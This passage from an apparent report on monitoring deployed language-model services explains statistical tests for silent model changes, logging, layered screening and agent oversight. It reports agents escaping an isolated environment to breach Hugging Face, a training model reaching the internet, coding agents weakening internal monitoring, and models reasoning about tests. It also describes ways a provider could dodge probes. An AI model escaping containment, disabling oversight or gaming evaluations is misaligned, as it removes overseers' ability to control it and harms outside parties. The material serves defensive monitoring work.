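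In their experiments, the tester sends 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, and asks for a continuation of up to 50 tokens. She collects about ten continuations per prompt from each source. The software then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

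From these counts it calculates a distance between the two sources, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k within the reference + average k within the API − 2 × average k between the two

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 positions on average, as do two replies from the API, but a reply from the reference and one from the API match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the two sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero.

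To decide whether a distance of 6 is large, the software shuffles all the replies into two random groups, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one. This procedure, called a permutation test, limits false alarms to about 5 per cent without any assumption about how the model writes.

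With ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected quantised weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that make a provider's text recognisable) about three times in four, a median power of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested on Wikipedia. A tester can therefore notice a change without guessing what it was.

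In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 *endpoints*, each of which is one model served by one provider. All of them offered one of four Llama models, and 11 produced text that differed from the output of the weights Meta had released. Chance would explain only one or two such results. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from the original more than a different model would have, but the test could not show why.

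### Ranking replies against a local copy

If a tester repeatedly sends the openings of Wikipedia articles as prompts, a provider hiding a cheaper substitute could learn to recognise them and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make this harder in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by asking each question once and taking the questions from real user conversations. Because this gives only one reply per question, the tester also runs her own copy of the genuine model and has it answer each question 100 times.

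She then scores every reply by how surprising it is to the local copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the reply used. A reply made up of the most predictable words scores lowest. The next step is to see where the API's reply falls among the 100 local ones:

r = (local replies with a lower score + U × local replies with the same score) ÷ 100

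U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it runs something else, the values tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures this over *n* questions:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value of r, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would lie if the values were evenly spaced. A large ω² means uneven spacing, and the tester raises an alarm when a value at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time by chance.

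Zhu and colleagues used 100 questions per test and varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all. Averaged over that range, the rank test detected a four-bit Llama model 64 per cent of the time, a four-bit Mistral model 59 per cent and a four-bit Gemma model 39 per cent. The MMD test detected them 63, 50 and 21 per cent of the time. The rank test detected eight-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma only 5 per cent of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone. When a provider had secretly added a jailbreaking system prompt, the rank test detected it 86 to 90 per cent of the time on average.

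The drawback of the rank test is that it requires a local copy of the reference model. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD test needs only samples of text, whereas the rank test also needs the reference model's probabilities. An outsider can therefore use the rank test on Llama or Mistral models but not on GPT or Claude.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

With each token, some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that these numbers can reveal a change from a very short exchange. The paper's software sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log-probabilities. The prompt doesn't need to relate to what the developer changed, because retraining or compression usually alters weights throughout the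 model and so shifts the probabilities for almost any input.

The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, so the software repeats the request and averages the log-probability of each candidate token, once for an earlier period and once for a later one. The test statistic is the average difference:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

Here ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

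To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They report the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for one test an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
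|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test on text | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage is price. Log-probability tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. None of the methods did well on LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the weights hundreds or thousands of times less for the same number of steps. The greatest limitation is access, because only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

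The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues track 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, the software compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. It flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This very strict rule probably missed many smaller changes.

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft Azure had three changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, or about 0.3 a year. The other seven providers, which mainly serve open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1 a year. Anyone can check that an open-weight model's file has not changed, but a host may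 still change how it serves the model.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most APIs return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by a second group with the same lead author, describes a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. The method, black-box border input tracking (B3IT), uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first output token.

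It exploits *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks a token. If only two tokens are in contention and the model's internal score for the first exceeds that for the second by *d*, the probability of the first at temperature T is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens tied for the highest score each have a probability of 50 per cent. If an update raises the first token's score by only 0.05, its probability jumps to 99.3 per cent. On an ordinary prompt where the first token already leads by 1, the same shift has no visible effect, because the model picks that token practically every time before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the weights becomes almost impossible to detect on an ordinary prompt and extremely easy to detect on a border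 input.

Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round their numbers and servers add small fluctuations, so near-ties are common enough to find by trial and error. The method has two stages:

1. The software sends many one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. It keeps those that produce more than one answer and samples each of them 50 times as a reference. On most commercial endpoints, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests.
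2. At each later check, it sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with the reference.

In the simplest version, the test raises an alarm if either set of answers contains a token that is missing from the other. For a prompt with *k* equally likely answers, *n₁* reference samples and *n₂* new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most:

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

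With two possible answers, 50 reference samples and three new ones, this comes to 25 per cent, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. Ten new samples would reduce it to 0.2 per cent. Chauvin and colleagues kept three samples to save money and instead averaged a graded measure, the total variation distance, over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 0.5 if an even split has collapsed to one answer.

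B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9 in detecting altered versions of nine small models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

The field results come from two different sets of endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one on 78 per cent of them, but they did not monitor those endpoints for changes. They had earlier monitored a set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this criterion.

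Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, it recorded that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old name. Two more changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model at other hosts. The remaining five have no known explanation.

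### Checking what a reseller supplies

Many customers reach models through relays, which resell access to several developers' models under one account. A relay can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this substitution. The test prompts a model to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and the options they favour differ from one model to another.

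The tester first asks five such questions 1,000 times each through a source she trusts, usually the developer's own API, and stores the answers. To audit a relay, she asks each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests. For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often the two sources gave each answer:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The expected counts are those she would see if both sources shared the same preferences. Each question yields a p-value, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five into one:

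T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This formula gives great weight to any single strong result. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the ordinary average of the five is 0.4, which looks like chance, but the combined p-value is about 0.005. This weighting is useful when two models share most of their preferences, or when a relay has learned to recognise some of the questions.

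Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, pairing each claimed model with every different model that might actually be running. The average p-value was below 0.005 for each of the 240 pairings. One audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. In simulations, they could also use the stored answers to identify the substitute almost every time, provided that it was among the candidates. If a relay diverted half of its requests, the estimate of that share was typically wrong by about six percentage points.

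The test is much less reliable as evidence of fraud, because a relay can serve the right model with different settings. When the suspect endpoint still ran DeepSeek's model but added an instruction to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, for example, it passed at most 1 per cent of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 per cent under smaller changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A customer could easily conclude, wrongly, that her supplier is cheating. This is less of a problem for a deployer who wants to know whether her system has changed, since a new system prompt is also an update.

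| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | What it tends to miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Text, plus a reference sample | About 250 | Slight changes in numerical precision |
| Rank test | Text, plus a local copy of the model | 100 | Eight-bit compression; unusable on closed models |
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log-probabilities | 24 in the field study, spread over a day | Small LoRA updates; changes that spare the first token |
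| B3IT | Text at the lowest temperature | 15 | Endpoints with no border inputs or with hidden reasoning |
| Relay test | Text, plus stored answers from a trusted source | 250 | Takes changed settings for a substitute model |

### The problem of repeated looks

A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single comparison, but a deployer who runs it every hour will get about 1.2 false alarms a day (24 × 0.05). At 189 endpoints, the same hourly test would produce about 227 a day. People soon stop investigating alarms that come this often.

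An auditor could demand stronger evidence at each check, as both field studies did with their 12 standard deviations and four-day waits. These rules cut false alarms, but neither group can say how often the remaining ones occur. She could also divide the 5 per cent threshold among all the checks she plans. With hourly checks for a year, the threshold for each would be about 0.0006 per cent, and most small changes would go unnoticed.

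A sequential test solves the problem by accumulating evidence over time instead of starting afresh at each check. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains it as a betting game. The tester starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets on each new observation that the system has changed. Her fortune after observation *t* is:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ, with W₀ = 1

Sₜ is the payout per unit staked. The bettor must choose bets whose expected payout is at most 1 if nothing has changed, so the game is at best fair. She raises an alarm when her fortune reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate she will accept. For a rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

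In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long she plays. The guarantee follows from this fact, so the 5 per cent limit applies to the whole period of monitoring, not to each check. Someone who ran such tests indefinitely on 189 unchanged endpoints should expect no more than about nine false alarms in total.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses the same framework to monitor whether a system's risk exceeds a set level. The bets commonly take this form:

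Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜδₜ), with M₀ = 1

M is the tester's fortune, δₜ is how far an observation departs from what she would expect without a change, and λₜ is the size of her bet. She has to set λₜ from past observations only, because if she could choose it after seeing the result, she would win every time and the guarantee would not hold.

Suppose a border input has produced answers A and B equally often. The tester sets δ to +1 for A and −1 for B and always bets half her fortune on A, so each A multiplies her fortune by 1.5 and each B by 0.5. The average multiplier is 1 as long as the answers remain evenly split. If an update makes the model always answer A, her fortune reaches 17.1 after seven answers and 25.6 after eight, which triggers the alarm. An update that favoured B would shrink her fortune instead, so she could divide her starting money into two equal funds and use one to bet on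 A and the other to bet on B, each time betting half of what the fund holds. She would then detect a change to always answering A, or always answering B, after ten answers.

The guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. If the split was 60 to 40 from the start but the tester assumed it was even, a well-chosen series of bets would eventually raise an alarm without any update. Server load could also cause a false alarm if it shifted the split. She can allow for this by designing the bets to detect only a share above a tolerated limit, such as 65 per cent, but she would then miss smaller changes.

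### What an alarm means

An alarm means that something changed, but not necessarily that the system has become less safe. Fixing a dangerous jailbreak and accidentally weakening refusals both change the model's probabilities, so either would trigger the same alarm.

The change may also be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the MMD test detected a difference every time. The service was omitting the leading space from each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored it, the test detected a difference only 21 per cent of the time. In the log-probability study, one flagged change at the host Chutes altered the tokens but not their probabilities, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts numbers back into text.

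A test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that safety has stayed the same. Suppose a provider removes a filter that blocked questions about making explosives. The model will respond exactly as before to prompts such as the letter "x", random colours and Wikipedia openings, because the filter never affected them. To detect the change, a deployer's tests would have to include requests that the filter should block.

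These tests would also often miss faults that affect few requests. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, for example, at first affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had been equally likely to be misrouted, a B3IT check of 15 requests would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of including an affected reply, and a single odd reply might not have triggered an alarm.

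An alarm is useful mainly because it shows a deployer when to look. She can then rerun her regression suite, as described in "Testing again after an update", and compare the results with outputs she saved before the alarm. Knowing roughly when the change happened also helps her separate customer complaints made before it from those made after.

### Terms of service and other obstacles

Some providers' contracts may forbid this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Cohere, which earned the highest share of the points available to it on the Scorecard, does so explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, more broadly prohibit using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

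A deployer who checks a service she pays for is probably at less risk under a competition clause than a rival developer or a researcher who publishes comparisons of several companies. But the wording largely lets the provider decide whether the clause applies. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports at the time named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

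Providers can also make testing harder without a contract. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on requests made through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. This blocked the one-token requests that make log-probability tracking cheap. Chauvin and colleagues report no reason for the change, and it may have been unrelated to monitoring. A provider that wanted to evade monitoring could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored probabilities, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

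Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The bar on commercial purposes could exclude most deployers, who test because their business depends on the product. The notice requirement could undermine the test if notice had to come first, since a provider that knows when to expect the probes can handle them differently from ordinary queries.

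## Logging and monitoring live use

Probes such as the letter "x" can show a deployer that her system has changed, but not how the change affects her customers. To learn that, she has to log real use, pick out the few exchanges that deserve a closer look, and get them quickly to someone who can act.

Real use can also show where test results are misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often "metagame", or roughly, reason about the test they think they are taking. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This surprised the company, since one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing the models' safety, though it poorly predicted how often they would ignore a warning.

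### What a log needs to contain

Suppose the online shop's assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger at 2.14 in the morning, and an engineer investigates at nine. The transcript shows what went wrong but not why. By nine the shop may have changed the prompt, and the host may have moved the assistant to another server, so she can't reconstruct the event from the current system. She needs a record of each part of the system as it was at 2.14.

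| Field | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Time of each step, with identifiers for the request, session and account | Which events belong together, their order, and whether they came before or after an update |
| Model snapshot, server and route | Whether the failures share a version or a faulty server, as in Anthropic's 2025 routing bug |
| Full text sent to the model, with the version of the system prompt | Whether stray instructions got in, as at xAI in July 2025 |
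| Documents retrieved and notes read from memory | Where a false or planted statement came from |
| Filter version, score and decision | Whether the filter missed the exchange or never ran |
| Each tool call, with the tool's version, the data sent and the result | What the system actually did |
| Agent and job identifiers | Which agent acted, who started it and which other agents it worked with |

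The model field has to contain the name of a snapshot, not an alias. If the provider returns only the alias, the best substitute is the timestamp, which the engineer can compare with the provider's changelog.

Logs also have to be kept until someone investigates a fault, which took more than two weeks for Anthropic's 2025 routing bug. A deployer who deleted her logs after 14 days would have lost the records of the first failures and of the normal days before them, which she needed for comparison. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months once its rules for such systems take effect. But European privacy law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. One compromise is to delete the text of conversations early and keep the version numbers, filter scores and times, though Rao and colleagues cite a warning that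 timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended write-once storage for agents' transcripts, partly to prevent accidental edits. The advice covers only training, but a deployer whose agents can reach its servers has the same reason to follow it.

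Even a careful deployer will hold only part of the record, because the developer and the host log their own parts of the system. According to research that Rao and colleagues collected, a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and passes on what it learns. A shared request identifier would help each company find its part of the record, but the companies might still be unable to combine the parts. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

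Combining logs is also technically awkward. If two companies' clocks differ by two seconds and an agent makes several calls a second, a result may appear in the merged log before the request that produced it. Participants in the NIST workshops also noted that employers' logs miss some use, because staff sometimes ask AI services work questions from their personal accounts.

### Screening ten million conversations

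A large service can't pay people to read everything, so it screens its traffic with software first. Suppose it handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A classifier checks them all, with a *sensitivity* of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of harmful conversations, and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It therefore flags 95 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones each day.

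The share of alerts that are real depends on how common the harm is:

share of alerts that are real = πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* is the sensitivity, and *f* is the false positive rate. In the example, about one alert in 1,050 points to a harmful conversation. At five minutes each, one day's alerts would take a person more than 8,000 hours to read.

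A second stage makes reviewing the alerts manageable. A larger, more expensive model reads only the 100,000 or so flagged conversations. If it has the same error rates as the classifier and its mistakes are independent, it passes on about 90 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. About one alert in 12 is then real, and a dozen people could read them all in a working day. However, the two stages together miss ten of the 100 harmful conversations instead of five.

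This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two stages make errors independently. A classifier and a larger model may both mistake a scene from a crime novel for a real plan. Suppose the second stage wrongly sends reviewers 10 per cent of the harmless conversations that the classifier flagged, instead of 1 per cent. The reviewers then receive about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 is real. An operator should therefore measure the second stage on conversations that the first stage has flagged, because its error rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

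She also has to decide how sensitive to make the first stage, since conversations it misses never reach the second. If she raises its sensitivity to 99 per cent and accepts a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the second stage has to process 500,000 conversations a day. The reviewers receive about 94 harmful conversations instead of 90, along with 5,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Catching four more harmful conversations might justify the extra work if they contain instructions to make a weapon, but probably not if they contain rude language.

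OpenAI described a system with four such stages on 29 October 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, it covers training, evaluations and internal use, and in adapted form part of the external use of the company's models:

1. *Activation probes*, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of false alarms.
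2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. One kind looks for security incidents that call for intervention, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, further software compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

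NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI sends its largest training runs and its internal use of Codex, its programming agent, straight to the reviewing model, without using the probes. These probes require access to a model's internal activity, so a deployer who reaches the model through an API can't use them and has to begin with a classifier that reads text.

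The first stage's miss rate is the hardest number to measure because nobody reads the conversations it passes. Correct labels for live traffic are also often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag.

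Random sampling is a slow way to find rare harm. In the example of 10 million conversations, the first stage misses five harmful ones a day. A 5 per cent sample would send the second stage an extra 495,000 conversations a day, nearly five times as many as the classifier flags, and would catch one of the missed conversations about every four days. A month of sampling would find about seven, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 95 per cent from one of 93 per cent.

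An operator can find more failures on the same budget by choosing which logs to read. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most valuable data for safety evaluation. But a sample chosen for being suspicious can't be used directly to estimate how common a failure is, so the operator also needs to read some logs at random.

People are still involved at the end of the monitoring process, but they see less and less of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them. The company is connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses and leaving high-impact decisions to people. It advises other organisations to start with read-only scans and reviews of past alerts before automating live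 responses.

### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

A classifier finds the kinds of harm its makers thought of. To discover others, an operator has to look at patterns of use across all conversations, preferably without reading the private conversations themselves. Anthropic's Clio, published in 2024, was an early and influential attempt to do this. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, a model names and summarises each group, and analysts see only the groups. Clio discards groups with too few people and checks the summaries again for private information.

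Anthropic has also checked its classifiers by comparing them with Clio, and found that they had missed some harmful material in translation requests and had flagged harmless discussions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. The mistakes of each kind shared a theme, which makes them easier to see in a group than one at a time.

Discarding small groups protects privacy but also hides rare problems. Suppose an operator shows only groups of at least 100 people. If an update makes a chatbot reveal strangers' addresses to 60 customers, their conversations may never appear as a group. Lowering the limit to 20 would reveal the problem but also make it easier for analysts to identify individuals. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on this "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The developers also acknowledged that Clio can't establish what a user intended, and that patterns found among Claude's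 users may not hold for other systems.

Anthropic later based its reports on AI in the economy on Clio, and OpenAI worked with economists on a study of ChatGPT use that published only aggregated results. Urania, which Google researchers published in 2025, aims for a stronger guarantee called *differential privacy*. An analysis M has this property if, for any two sets of conversations D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S:

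P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one person barely changes what the analysis is likely to publish, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise to the counts. If each person counts once and ε is 0.1, the noise typically shifts a count by about ten. An analyst would still see a problem grow from 500 people to 1,000 after an update, but not from five to ten. Aggregate analysis is therefore best at finding common and unexpected problems, and a deployer still needs to screen individual conversations for rare ones.

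### Comparing alerts before and after an update

Counting alerts before and after an update is the most obvious way to judge it from live use, but can be very misleading. The table continues the example of 10 million conversations a day and two stages of screening, assuming that people then review every alert correctly.

| | First-stage alerts | Second-stage alerts | Cases people confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
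| Before the update | 100,094 | 1,090 | 90 |
| The update doubles the harm | 100,188 | 1,180 | 180 |
| The harm stays the same, but the first stage's false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1% | 110,094 | 1,190 | 90 |
| Typical daily variation by chance | 315 | 33 | 10 |

Doubling the number of harmful conversations adds 94 first-stage alerts, which is well within normal daily variation. A slight rise in false positives, which a change in the model's style can cause, adds 10,000. At the second stage, the two cases look almost the same. Only confirmed cases show which update did harm, so a deployer who wants to compare versions needs people to review at least a random sample of the alerts.

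A fall in alerts can be just as misleading. Monitors often rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If a new version writes down less of its reasoning, such as an intention to cheat, alerts may fall even though its behaviour is no better. OpenAI says it tests monitorability before deployment for this kind of reason. Alerts will also fall if a stricter filter stops conversations before the monitor has anything to flag, and OpenAI notes that such blocking limits what it can learn about the model itself.

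If a deployer replaces the monitor on the same day as the product's model, she can't tell which change affected the alert rate. She can separate the two effects by running the new monitor on conversations from before the update, if she kept them and recorded which version of the monitor scored them.

Other causes lie outside the system. A school holiday changes who is using a chatbot, and a newly published jailbreak can raise the number of attacks overnight. A *staged release* controls for most of these causes by giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users while the rest keep the old one, so that both groups use the product over the same period and under the same outside conditions. The deployer should assign whole users rather than single requests, because a conversation that switches between versions is weak evidence about either. Volunteers and employees are a poor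 choice for the first group, since they may use the product differently or run different builds, as Anthropic's staff did in 2026.

A staged release takes longer to reveal rare harm than many deployers might expect. Suppose 1 per cent of users get the new version, and it handles 100,000 conversations a day. At the old rate, one conversation a day would be harmful, and the screening would confirm about nine cases in ten days. If the deployer decides in advance to treat 15 or more confirmed cases in ten days as a sign of trouble, chance alone would produce that many about 4 per cent of the time when the rate hasn't changed. If the update had doubled the rate of harm, the expected count would be 18, and the threshold would be reached about 79 per cent of the time. A deployer who wants to check every day and stop early needs a sequential test instead.

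A tenfold increase in harmful conversations would almost certainly show on the first day. To detect a doubling, she needs about a million conversations with the new version, which takes ten days with 1 per cent of users or one day with 10 per cent. Either way, about 20 harmful conversations would take place before she could be reasonably sure. The smaller group limits the harm done while people then investigate and decide. Each further day adds about two harmful conversations at 1 per cent, 20 at 10 per cent, and 200 if everyone already has the update.

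Staging does not help with a problem that nobody is counting, such as the sycophancy that OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o missed.

### When every step looks harmless

Most of these methods treat a conversation as a short exchange that a reviewer can judge on its own. But an *agent* may work for hours and take hundreds of actions, none of which looks wrong. For example, a company might ask an agent to find out why a weekly sales report keeps failing. The agent opens a table of customer records, which it has permission to read, and copies some rows into a test file, as a programmer might. Later it uploads its test files to an outside service that helps find faults in code. The upload alone looks like ordinary debugging, but a monitor that tracks the file from the first step can detect that customers' data is leaving the company.

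Checking each step separately also produces too many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 steps has an 87 per cent chance of at least one alert (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Staff would have to review nearly every long session. A monitor that judges the whole session can use later steps to clear up a doubtful one, but it costs more to run because it processes far more text.

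OpenAI changed its monitoring as well as its tests after the incidents inside the company with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access and added *trajectory-level monitoring*, which examines the sequence of actions as a whole. The company also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it before restoring limited access. OpenAI argues that the persistence that helps such a model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

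The timing of checks matters more for agents than for chatbots. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed each session after it had ended, which was too late to stop a mistake, though the company could still learn from it. By August, the company was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

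The October system goes further for the largest training runs and internal Codex use. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewing model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. The second check is sensible because details may be lost from the agent's working text when it writes the summary. A single turn can be long, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

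An alert about an agent is useful only if someone can find the agent and stop it. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature, which makes it hard to follow one agent across several companies' systems. Tracking is easier inside a single company. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, which gives each research job a unique identifier and checks that identifier whenever the job requests output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a job's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. The system covers research, not ChatGPT or the public API, which have their own controls.

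### Detection in the Hugging Face breach

The clearest published case of logging without monitoring comes from OpenAI's own tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running an internal research model broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not a public product, but failing to detect such a breach would be just as serious in a deployed system.

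OpenAI had plenty of records, but nothing examined them as they came in. An August investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that they had exchanged. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the evaluations where the breach began. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

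OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI said, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, that this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents.

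The replay is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI had expanded the monitors because of this incident, so it was testing them on a case it already understood in detail. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. A replay also can't show whether staff would have recognised the alert as urgent among the others that arrived that day.

A real case in September is better evidence, because the monitors had to detect it as it happened. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet through a network setting that OpenAI had misconfigured. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This single case isn't enough to estimate the monitors' sensitivity, because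 it doesn't show how many similar events they missed.

Monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing. In October, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened parts of the company's monitoring while changing code, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. After an update, a day without alerts may mean either that the system is behaving well or that the monitor is no longer running. A deployer can check the monitor by regularly sending a harmless test case that should trigger an alert and confirming that the alert reaches the person on duty.

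## Repairing a deployed system and checking the repair

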